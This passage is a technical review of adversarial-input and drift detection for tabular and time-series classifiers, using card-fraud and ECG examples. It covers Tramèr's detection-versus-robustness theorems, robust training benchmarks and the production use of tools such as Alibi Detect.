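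Fewer studies address situations closer to fraud. Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, consider applicants who misstate their age or salary to get credit insurance. They propose showing an expert which columns are critical to the classifier's decision on each application, so that she can verify those entries. An applicant who knew about the check could still forge documents, but would need them for the columns that matter most to the decision.

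In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a detector built for network intrusion, but they identify adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered rows, as the most common defence for tabular data. The only defence they consider specific to tabular data adds engineered constraints that genuine rows satisfy automatically and altered rows are likely to break. This defence fails if the attacker takes the constraints into account. Like rule checking, it also fails against a thief who makes real payments.

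### Attacks on time series

Tests on time series cover more datasets, but the attacks are simple. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) treats altered series as outliers. Its detector measures how complex and chaotic normal series are and flags new series whose measurements are unusual. At best, 97% of its decisions were correct. Suppose it were equally accurate on altered and normal recordings, and a hospital had 10 altered recordings in every 10,000. Only 3% of the recordings it flagged would be altered.

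The attacks came from a public collection of altered UCR series. One of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every reading up or down by exactly 0.1, whichever increases the classifier's error. A flat stretch of signal becomes jagged, with jumps of 0.2 wherever the shift changes direction, so FGSM is a fairly easy test for a detector.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, make the trace visible by turning a series into a picture. The pixel in row $t$ and column $u$ is the difference between two readings:

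$$R(t,u) = \lvert x(t) - x(u) \rvert$$

In a picture of the time series, a regular heartbeat produces a repeating pattern, and the adversarial alteration adds small specks. Two standard image filters weaken or strengthen the specks while hardly changing a normal picture. The detector summarises the original picture and the two filtered ones with two numbers each. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal data, then flags any series whose six numbers fall outside that boundary.

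The attacker again knew the classifier but not the detector. The new method ranked significantly above the 2020 one on the same attacks and on two stronger ones. It also worked on all 85 datasets, whereas the older method failed to produce usable measurements on 13. It was 3.65 times as fast on average, but slower on the longest series, because a series of 2,709 readings becomes an image of 7.3 million pixels. Users can also expect many false alarms, because the researchers set the boundary to exclude about 10% of normal training series.

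Real recordings contain electrical noise, so the researchers also tested whether the six numbers can be used to distinguish noise from attacks. In plots for two datasets, noisy series were clearly separate from both altered and normal ones, which the researchers take as confirmation that the method can tell noise from attacks. But the detector flags anything unlike normal data, so it would probably flag the noisy series too. To prevent this, the hospital would have to include typical noise in its training data or add a step that separates noise from attacks.

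*Detecting adversarial examples for time series classification and its performance evaluation* (2021), by Teraoka and Tamura, trains a supervised detector on altered series as well as normal ones. One version doubles the list of classes, so that "normal beat" and "altered normal beat" become separate answers. According to Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, the detector was more accurate than the 2020 method in most cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because the supervised detector was trained on the kinds of attack it must recognise.

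Attackers can make the trace they leave less visible without knowing the detector. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that a standard image attack left square-shaped jumps in the ECG that no heart would produce, and presents an attack that makes smooth alterations instead. A detector that works on jagged attacks may miss smooth ones. Some researchers have strengthened the heartbeat classifier itself. In *ECG-ATK-GAN*, Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021) built one to stay accurate on altered ECGs and tested it against six attacks on two datasets.

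None of these time-series detectors was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked, and Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar leave that test to future work. Before relying on one, the hospital could at least test it on smoothly altered copies of its own recordings and count the false alarms on noisy but genuine ones.

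## Why is detection a weaker guarantee than robust training?

A detector can at best stop an altered payment, and somebody still has to decide what to do with it. Robust training aims for a classifier that labels the altered payment correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves how much of one guarantee follows from the other.

### Training on the worst alteration

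Ordinary training chooses the classifier's parameters $\theta$ so that the average loss $\ell$ on the training data is small. Robust training first replaces each training input with the permitted alteration that does the most damage:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of $x$, such as all inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For neural networks, developers usually approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves it back into $\Delta(x)$ if it has left, and repeats. The network then learns to give the altered input its true label, a procedure called adversarial training.

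PGD can miss the worst alteration, so a failed attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail. That proof requires a certificate, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as a rigorous lower bound on the distance within which the classifier's answer cannot change. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w^\top x + b$, this distance is exactly $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. If $w = (3, 4)$ and a payment has $w^\top x + b = 10$, every payment within a Euclidean distance of 2 gets the same answer. For most networks the exact distance is too hard to compute, so certification methods compute a safe underestimate.

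Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If the best known attack leaves 75% of the test payments correctly classified, and 60% are correct with a certificate, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy and an attack's success rate add up to 100% only if the attack starts from inputs that the classifier got right. A classifier that misclassifies 10% of payments before an attack, and half of the others after it, has a robust accuracy of 45%.

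### Two guarantees at the same distance

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system $g$, which either returns a class or rejects the input, written $\bot$. He compares its errors with those of a classifier $f$ that must always answer. For a distance $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the robust risks are

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f) = P\big[\,f(\hat x) \ne y \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x) \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

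$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\det}(g) = P\big[\,g(x) \ne y, \text{ or } g(\hat x) \notin \{y,\bot\} \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x) \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

The system $g$ must classify the unaltered input correctly, which rules out a detector that rejects everything. On altered inputs, $g$ may give the right answer or reject the input.

A classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ is therefore also a robust detector at $\varepsilon$, one that never needs to raise an alarm. Detection is the weaker guarantee because a robust detector can exist at distances where no robust classifier does. Suppose the issuer's table has one column, in which every legitimate payment has the value 0 and every fraudulent one has the value 3. A detector that rejects all values except 0 and 3 is robust at any distance below 3. A classifier with its boundary at 1.5 is robust at any distance below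 1.5, and no classifier can do better. At a distance of 2, both kinds of payment can be moved to 1.5, where any classifier must give them the same label and so misclassify one of them.

### From a detector to a classifier

In the example, detection works at twice the distance that robust classification does. Tramèr's main theorem shows that, for any metric, detection can't gain more than this factor of two if computing time doesn't matter. Given a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$, he constructs a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$.

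The classifier $f$ runs $g$ on the input $\hat x$ and, if $g$ accepts it, returns $g$'s answer. If $g$ rejects it, $f$ searches for any input $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $g$ accepts and returns $g$'s answer for $x'$. If no such input exists, $f$ guesses.

To see why this works, suppose $g$ is robust at $\varepsilon$ on a payment $x$ of class $y$, and a thief changes $x$ to $\hat x$, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ away.

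1. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, its answer is $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because the original payment $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it.
3. The search may find some other payment $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality that payment is also close to the original:

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

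Within this distance $g$ either rejects or answers $y$. It accepted $x'$, so the answer is $y$.

The classifier is right wherever the detector is robust, so $R^{\varepsilon/2}(f) \le R^{\varepsilon}_{\det}(g)$. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on normal inputs, because it copies every answer the detector gives. The argument resembles a standard one showing that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

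The issuer can't use the construction to turn its detector into a robust classifier because the search takes too long. With 20 columns and ten candidate values in each, there are $10^{20}$ rows to try, which would take about three million years at a million rows a second. A gradient-based search is faster but may miss the rows that matter.

Converting a detector into a robust classifier this way is slow but needs no additional training data, and Tramèr thinks this makes the result informative. Robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones. Nobody has yet found a way to use slow computation to make a classifier much more robust with the same data, so a detector that implies such a classifier deserves suspicion. If current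 methods can't achieve robust classification at $\varepsilon/2$, they probably can't achieve robust detection at $\varepsilon$ either.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse theorem starts with a classifier $f$ that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and constructs a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects $\hat x$ if $f$ classifies any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ differently from $\hat x$ itself, and otherwise returns $f(\hat x)$.

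Suppose an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon$ away, and let $x^*$ be the point halfway between them. Since $x^*$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ and $f$ is robust at that distance, $f(x^*) = y$. The point $x^*$ is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, so if the detector accepts $\hat x$, then $f(\hat x) = f(x^*) = y$.

This direction lowers clean accuracy, the share of normal inputs that get the right answer. The detector also rejects normal inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. If the classifier is right on 95% of normal payments and robust on 80%, the detector rejects 15% of payments that the classifier would have labelled correctly, which is 1,500 false alarms on a day with 10,000 normal payments. A certified classifier can replace the slow search with a quick check of whether the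 certificate covers $\varepsilon/2$, but certificates underestimate the distance to the boundary, so it rejects even more normal inputs.

### A plausibility check for published detectors

The first theorem lets a reader compare the results of any detector with those of robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much longer. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors for images. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

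$$1 - R^{\varepsilon}_{\det} \ge 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{classification error})$$

where FNR is the share of altered inputs that the detector misses. For example, a detector with an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 19% and a classification error of 5% has a robust accuracy of at least 56%. A detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported these rates for CIFAR-10, but at half the distance the best robust classifier that Tramèr knew of reached only 10%. For a detector by Miller and colleagues (2019), the corresponding figures were 75% and 30%.

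Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than the state of the art. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better, which fits most of them but not all. Seven were ahead by more than 20 percentage points, two by 11 to 13 points and three by 2 to 7 points. Where he used the bound, the gaps are at least this large, because the bound counts an input twice if it causes two kinds of error.

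The comparison doesn't prove that any of the claims is wrong, and the classifiers used in it date from about 2019 to 2021. But none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, and most tested only fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks later broke many of these and other detectors. Certified systems, whose figures are proven, behave as the theorems predict. A certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255 per pixel value, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

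The issuer can run the same check on any detector it is offered. If the detector flags 1% of normal payments and misses 10% of altered ones, and the classifier errs on 2%, the implied robust accuracy is at least 87%. The issuer should then ask whether any classifier for similar tables is that robust at half the distance. A single AUROC, such as those reported for the adversarial autoencoder, is not enough for this check.

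### One changed category

Tramèr doesn't discuss categorical columns, so this argument is a deduction from his proofs. Suppose distance is the number of columns an attacker has changed. A detector robust at $\varepsilon = 1$ catches any single change, and the theorem turns it into a classifier robust at a distance of ½. Changing even one column moves a row by a distance of 1, so the classifier isn't guaranteed to correct any change.

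A parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a message even, can detect a single flipped bit but can't locate it. For example, suppose a table has three yes/no columns and every unaltered row has an even number of ones. The row 000 is legitimate, while 011, 101 and 110 are fraudulent. A detector that rejects every row with an odd number of ones catches all single changes. But 001 could have come from 000 or 011, which have different labels, so no classifier can be right in both cases. In general, being able to detect up to $k$ changes allows correcting up to $k/2$, rounded down.

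The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt a claim that a detector can catch one faked category. Like the parity bit, a rule between columns can expose the fake, for example when a faked device type contradicts the browser. The claim still needs testing, because a thief can evade the rule by changing both columns to match.

The converse theorem can fail for categorical data. Its proof needs a point halfway between the original row and the altered one, and no such point exists when the rows differ in only one categorical column. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the constructed detector searches for rows within ½ of the input, finds only the input itself and never rejects anything. When two columns have changed, the row with only one of the changes is halfway. But if that row is impossible because it breaks a rule, a test restricted to possible rows doesn't check the classifier's answer on it.

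Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, state a similar condition explicitly. Their theorem about a related defence applies only if the permitted alteration can be divided into thirds, which is possible for distances between numbers but not for a single changed category.

Both of Tramèr's proofs also require a true metric, and some realistic measures of an attack are not metrics. For example, the costs that Kireev and colleagues assign to a thief's changes can allow a change in one direction but not the reverse. The search in the first theorem may therefore find a payment that the thief could never have reached from the original one.

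Dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between recordings after stretching them to match, violates the triangle inequality. For the series $a = (0,0,0,1)$, $b = (0,1,1,1)$ and $c = (1,1,1,1)$, the distance is 0 from $a$ to $b$ and 1 from $b$ to $c$, but 3 from $a$ to $c$. Taking square roots doesn't help, since $\sqrt 3$ is more than 1. For ECG attacks limited by this distance, neither theorem establishes how much harder classification is than detection.

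### A rejected input still needs an answer

The robust risk with detection counts the rejection of an altered input as a complete success. But after a rejection, the cardholder is still waiting to pay, and the patient still needs a diagnosis. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can also alter many recordings slightly, leaving the cardiologist with many alarms to review.

*ATRO* (2020) assigns a fixed penalty $c$ to each rejection and a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer. If $c = 0$, the system can reject every input without penalty. With two classes, rejection is pointless if $c$ is at least ½, because guessing by coin toss has an expected penalty of ½.

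A fixed penalty for rejection treats a barely altered input like a heavily altered one. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) argues that the penalty should be higher for small alterations, because a good classifier could have handled them. Its example is an earlier method for handwritten digits that did well by the usual measures, rejecting 1.82% of normal images and reaching 75.5% robust accuracy with detection for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But for 99.3% of the test images, the method rejected some alteration no larger than 0.02.

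They therefore count the rejection of an alteration smaller than $\alpha\varepsilon$ as an error, while larger alterations, up to $\varepsilon$, may be rejected freely. With $\alpha = 0$ this is Tramèr's risk with detection, and with $\alpha = 1$ rejection never helps. For two classes, they prove a bound for a system that rejects every input within a distance $\delta\varepsilon$ of a classifier's decision boundary. Its error is at most the classifier's own robust error at the distance

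$$\varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}$$

The best choice is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\varepsilon' = (1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon/2$. If the issuer may reject any altered payment, it needs a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$. If it must answer correctly for alterations of up to $\varepsilon/2$, it needs robustness at $3\varepsilon/4$. The advantage of detection shrinks steadily as the issuer allows less rejection.

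Chen and colleagues' method, which builds on this idea, reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, even under strong adaptive attacks. They tested it only on images.

Palumbo and colleagues combine rejection with transduction, in which the defender also trains on the unlabelled inputs it is about to classify. According to their theory, if some classifier is robust at a distance of 2, transduction alone can handle alterations of up to 1, and transduction with rejection up to 3. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds a suitable model. Their system reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10, against 66.6% for the best earlier classifier, though the comparison favours their system because only it could reject images. Retraining for each batch would be too slow for card payments, but perhaps not for ECGs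 that a hospital analyses overnight.

### Detection and mitigation

A system can also respond to a suspicious input by computing a better answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, call this mitigation. In their setting, an attacker with limited computing power submits a batch of inputs. In defence by detection, the detector must flag the batch unless nearly all of the classifier's answers are correct. In defence by mitigation, a second algorithm may replace the answers, and it must flag the batch unless nearly all of its own answers are correct.

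For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigation algorithm does. A detector becomes a mitigation algorithm if it passes on the classifier's answers along with its own flag. Conversely, a detector can run the mitigation algorithm and flag the batch when its answers differ too much from the classifier's. If the classifier and the mitigation algorithm each err on at most 1% of normal payments, they disagree on at most 2%. If an attack makes the classifier err on 10% of a batch while the mitigation algorithm still errs on at most 1%, they disagree on at least 9%, so the detector can flag the batch.

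This result seems stronger than Tramèr's because the conversion is fast and needs no limit on the size of the alterations, but the mitigation algorithm may still flag a batch, so it never has to answer the hardest inputs. Tramèr's classifier must answer every time, which is why it needs the slow search and is robust over only half the distance.

The equivalence doesn't hold for generative tasks, in which one input has many valid outputs. Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task that, under cryptographic assumptions, allows mitigation but not detection. Two correct models can produce different outputs for the same input, so disagreement between them isn't evidence of an error. A payment or a heartbeat has one true class, so this exception doesn't affect the issuer or the hospital.

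### Robust training on tables

Most results on robust training come from images, but *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested it on five tabular datasets with rules relating their columns. The attack first follows the network's gradient, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the rows where that failed. To count as a success, an altered row must obey the rules and stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the original. The table shows the accuracy of five kinds of neural network without and with the attack, in per cent. In the credit dataset, the attacker wants approval for a loan that the borrower will not repay. In the phishing dataset, the attacker wants a fraudulent web page to pass as legitimate.

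| Network | Credit, ordinary training | Credit, adversarial training | Phishing, ordinary training | Phishing, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 / 7.9 | 73.9 / 70.3 | 93.6 / 8.9 | 93.9 / 56.7 |
| RLN | 68.3 / 0.0 | 69.5 / 63.0 | 94.4 / 10.8 | 95.2 / 56.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 / 2.4 | 65.5 / 10.4 | 92.5 / 49.5 | 93.4 / 69.8 |
| STG | 66.4 / 53.6 | 15.6 / 12.1 | 93.3 / 58.0 | 94.3 / 90.0 |
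| TabNet | 67.4 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 93.4 / 11.0 | 99.5 / 91.8 |

Adversarial training often helps a lot. On the credit dataset, it raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3%. But it can also make a network much worse. On the same dataset, STG's robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, and TabNet stopped recognising bad loans altogether. The paper says that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in all cases, but its own results contradict this.

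The robust accuracy covers only the class that the attacker wants to disguise, and the accuracy without an attack seems to as well. Borrowers repaid 80% of the loans in the credit table, so a network that always gave the same answer would have an overall accuracy of at least 20%, not 0. A network that classified every web page as fraudulent would then score 100 / 100. TabNet's rise to 99.5 / 91.8 on phishing may therefore partly reflect more false alarms. An issuer that runs such a test should report the FPR next to the robust accuracy.

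The need for robust training also varied by dataset. On a malware dataset with 24,222 columns, every network had a robust accuracy of at least 93% even after ordinary training. On the phishing dataset, adding synthetic rows to the training data helped the defence withstand stronger attacks. When the attacker could perturb inputs ten times as far as in the main test, TabNet's robust accuracy stayed above 40% with these rows but fell to 0% without them. No method of generating the rows was best on every dataset, and the simplest, which mixes the columns of two rows from the same class, was often as good as any other.

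Tabular foundation models have low robustness without a defence. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on the same credit data, with an attacker who knew both the model and its context. Robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFN's second version and 10.2% for a competitor, TabICL. The paper's defence replaced rows in the context with adversarially altered ones, step by step, and left the model's parameters unchanged. This raised robust accuracy on the credit data from 9.9% to 41.2% and worked better than retraining the parameters.

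Conventional networks can still do better, but it is unclear by how much. Djilani and colleagues report 81.5% for STG after adversarial training on the credit data, while Simonetto and colleagues report 12.1%. The two teams share members and used the same attack, so the difference probably comes from the training settings. An issuer that tries adversarial training should therefore expect to spend time on those settings and check the result with and without an attack.

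### Robust trees

Developers can't use PGD on decision trees, which have no useful gradient. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) instead generates altered rows with a random search called Square Attack and adds them to the training data of tree models in cybersecurity, increasing that data by a quarter. In one experiment, accuracy under attack had collapsed before retraining. Retraining raised it to 32% at a distance of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3, which is still too low to call the classifier robust.

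A forest can also be robust by design. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) gives each tree a separate set of columns, so changing one column can affect only one tree. Robustness can then be certified by counting votes. If 15 of 21 trees vote for the right class, an attacker has to change at least five of those votes, so altering any four columns can't change the prediction. This holds regardless of the size of each change, which makes the method well suited to categorical columns.

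The drawback is that each tree sees only a small part of the data. The issuer would also have to give related columns to the same tree, because a thief who switches to a different stolen card changes the card type, the customer's average amount and the days since the previous purchase all at once. If these columns were split among three trees, that one purchase would flip all three votes.

For an ordinary tree ensemble, checking whether any small alteration changes the answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Pibiri and colleagues (2023) train a restricted kind of ensemble for which the check takes seconds. These ensembles were also more robust than ordinary ones, but less accurate on normal data.

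### The limits of robust training

The guarantee covers only the alterations in $\Delta(x)$. If the issuer trains against changes of up to 10% in the amount, the guarantee doesn't cover a thief who halves his purchase. Chen and colleagues note that robust models usually perform poorly against kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

Robust training can also reduce accuracy on normal inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates this with a table that has one strong column and many weak ones. Suppose the strong column is +1 or −1 and matches the true class 90% of the time. Each of 100 independent weak columns has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other. The average of the weak columns identifies the class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.4 can move that average from 0.2 to −0.2, which reduces the accuracy to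 2.3%. The same shift only moves the strong column from 1 to 0.6, so its sign doesn't change. A classifier that uses only the strong column is therefore right 90% of the time with or without the attack, but on normal data it is 7.7 points less accurate than one that uses the average of the weak columns.

This trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness also applies to detectors. If no classifier can combine high clean accuracy with robustness at distance 0.4, Tramèr's theorem implies that no detector can combine them at 0.8. Tramèr writes that the limit for detectors applies at half the classifier's distance, but this seems to be a slip, because a detector that is robust at 0.2 implies only a classifier that is robust at 0.1, which the limit at 0.4 doesn't rule out.

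Robust training also doesn't help with OOD inputs or drift, because every risk in these definitions is an average over the training distribution. A robust classifier still labels a fuel-card payment as legitimate or fraudulent, even if its training data contained none. When thieves switch to small grocery purchases, the rows stay the same but their true class changes from legitimate to fraudulent. The robust classifier keeps accepting these purchases and every small variation of them.

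## What does it take to run these detectors in production?

The issuer needs detectors even if its classifier is robust, and the number of alarms its staff can handle limits how sensitive the detectors can be.

### Alarms per day

Suppose 100 of every million payments are adversarial, a share $\pi$ of 0.01%. The precision of a detector is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

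The table compares two thresholds for a made-up detector over a million payments.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5% | 90% | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.18% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 60% | 60 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |

The issuer handles 10,000 payments a day, about one of which is adversarial, so a million payments take 100 days. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, the loose threshold creates 42 hours of work a day and the strict one creates 53 minutes.

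Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 30 more adversarial payments and adds 49,000 false alarms. If each stopped payment saves 500 euros, an extra alarm is worth about 31 cents on average. That might pay for an automatic text message asking the cardholder to confirm, but not for an analyst's review. Almost 500 honest customers a day would have to reply to these messages. The issuer could also use both thresholds, sending text messages for scores between the two and having an analyst review scores above the strict one.

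For half of the alarms to be correct at a TPR of 60%, the FPR would have to fall to 0.006%. The TPR is also less certain than the FPR. The issuer can measure the FPR on ordinary payments, but the TPR depends on the methods thieves use, which they may change once their payments start to fail.

### The state of Alibi Detect

Seldon released version 0.13.0 of the library on 11 December 2025. Since 22 January 2024, it has released new versions under the Business Source License, which makes the code public but restricts its use. The issuer can download and test this version for free but needs a commercial licence to run it on live payments. According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, a model is in production unless it is in an environment such as development, testing or staging. Non-profit educational institutions may use the library in production as long as they don't sell it or build it into something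 they sell. A teaching hospital would have to ask whether it qualifies.

Each version changes to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence four years after its release. Version 0.11.5, the first under the new terms, changes in January 2028, and version 0.13.0 in December 2029. Seldon (2024) said it changed the terms because the old licence and prices no longer reflected the value of its software, and because it wanted to keep others from profiting from its work.

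The issuer could instead use version 0.11.4 or an older one. Seldon's FAQ page has only placeholder text for the answer about older versions, but the Apache licence is irrevocable by its own terms. Seldon's *Releases* show that the 2023 versions were built for Python 3.11 and TensorFlow 2.12, so the issuer would have to maintain an ageing set of software or update the code on its own.

TrueFoundry, which sells a platform for running AI models and agents, bought Seldon in June 2026 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026). A month later, Bajaj (2026), in *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, said the purchase covered Seldon's "business and customers". TrueFoundry (2026) plans to feed Seldon's drift and outlier detection into its own platform. The company does not commit in either post to further releases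 of the Python library or to keeping its present licence terms. An issuer that wants a recent version should therefore get the price and maintenance period in writing first.

The table sorts the detectors by the kind of data in Seldon's worked examples.

| Data | Outliers | Adversarial inputs | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | isolation forest, Mahalanobis, variational autoencoder, both mixture models | none | Cramér–von Mises, Fisher's exact test, chi-squared, mixed-type, spot-the-diff, regressor uncertainty, online MMD and LSDD |
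| Time series | Prophet, Spectral Residual, Seq2Seq | none | context-aware MMD |
| Images | both autoencoders, likelihood ratio | adversarial autoencoder, model distillation | KS, MMD, learned-kernel MMD, classifier, spot-the-diff, classifier uncertainty, online MMD |
| Text | none | none | KS, MMD, classifier, context-aware MMD |

Spot-the-diff trains a classifier to tell old rows from new ones by comparing them with a few learned example rows, which an analyst can inspect. The regressor uncertainty detector monitors how uncertain a model that predicts numbers is. Many of the detectors accept more kinds of data than the table shows, and a KS test works on any numeric column. But neither running example has a ready-made template for detecting adversarial inputs, so the issuer and the hospital would have to build and validate their own.

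### Other tools

Several free libraries overlap with Alibi Detect. Evidently and NannyML monitor deployed models, mainly on tables. River handles data streams and continues scikit-multiflow. PyOD specialises in outliers and includes the nearest-neighbour detector that Alibi Detect lacks. Frouros detects drift both in batches of data and in error rates. *Frouros* (2022), a paper by the library's developers, reports that it has 28 methods, more than any library they compared it with, but that doesn't show how well the methods work.

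Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja (2024) compared Evidently, NannyML and Alibi Detect on data from real buildings in *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action*. In one case, a classifier used a room's temperature and carbon dioxide level to predict whether it was occupied. On 9 May 2021, the building switched from constant ventilation to ventilation based on air quality. The researchers compared about nine weeks of readings after the switch with about five weeks before it. All three tools offer a KS test, but their drift detection results differed.

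| Tool | Occupancy | Carbon dioxide | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi Detect | no drift | drift | drift |
| Evidently | no drift | drift | drift |
| NannyML | drift in 0% of chunks | drift in 20% | drift in 20% |

Alibi Detect and Evidently compared the two periods as a whole and raised an alarm if the p-value was below 0.05. By default, NannyML cuts the new data into ten chunks and flags a chunk if its KS gap is more than three standard deviations from the mean found in the training data. Müller and colleagues counted NannyML's result as a failure because it flagged fewer than half of the chunks.

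NannyML's rule may be more sensible here. The readings come every three minutes and depend heavily on each other, so a p-value that assumes independence is far too small. The researchers also had no independent record of which variables had drifted, and judged this largely from plots and averages. Their conclusion that Evidently is best for detecting drift in general therefore partly reflects their own definition of a correct answer.

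They also compared the alarms with the classifier's accuracy. In the week of 9 to 16 June, accuracy fell below the limit of 97%, and NannyML flagged the carbon dioxide readings for the same week. It flagged them again two chunks later, when accuracy was fine. The analysis used old data, so nobody acted on either alarm. Vendors' accounts give less detail. Bajaj names Best Buy, Verizon and PayPal among Seldon's customers, but gives no figures on what the detectors caught for them or how many false alarms the detectors raised.

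NannyML can also estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. If the classifier is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and its confidence is accurate, about 900 should be right. Like other methods that don't use labels, this method would miss the grocery fraud.

A newer comparison, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026), measured speed as well as detection on aerial photographs. When the photographs came from another source, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Alibi Detect's Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift in most batches of only 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance needed larger batches. Alibi Detect's KS test was faster than NannyML's. However, the detection rate counts alarms only on shifted batches, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

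Almansour and Tonguz also tried six single-image scores from a third library, PyTorch-OOD. These took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, excluding the classifier's own running time, and reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. The slowest, the Mahalanobis distance, had the highest AUROC. Neither study included River, Frouros or PyOD, and the results on aerial images may not carry over to tabular data.

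Default settings can matter as much as the choice of library. In Singh's no-drift test, the KS tests on the 14 columns of the Adult table raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30. Testing each column independently at 5% without a correction would be expected to raise alarms on about 15 days in 30. His software may have applied a correction by default, which would also explain why adding one made no difference. An issuer comparing tools should therefore set the significance level, the correction and the batch sizes itself.

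### Setting up the detectors

Suppose the issuer trained its classifier on payments from January to June. It can fit an OOD detector on payments from the same months, including known frauds. It can then set the threshold on July payments and test the detector on August payments, using a separate group of customers for each of the three steps. The drift detectors need their own random sample of payments that the classifier was not trained on.

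The reference rows must also come from the same software as the live ones. If the training table comes from a nightly database, the customer's average amount may already include payments made later that day, which the live system doesn't have yet. The detector would then report drift on its first day. Collecting the reference from logged live rows avoids this. If the issuer forgets to list the categorical columns for `TabularDrift`, the detector still runs, although Seldon added a warning in version 0.11.0.

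The issuer sets the threshold according to how many alarms it can handle. Ten false alarms a day among 10,000 payments is an FPR of 0.1%, so the threshold is the score that one in 1,000 held-out normal payments exceeds. With 10,000 held-out payments, only ten exceed the threshold, and the true FPR could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. Both ranges assume independent payments and are too narrow if a few customers make many of them.

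A detector meant to stop a payment has to run before the payment goes through. Speed probably won't be a problem if scoring takes a few milliseconds, but the card issuer has to decide what happens when the detector crashes or returns a score too late. Letting payments through unchecked gives thieves a reason to overload the detector, while holding them means that a software fault stops all payments.

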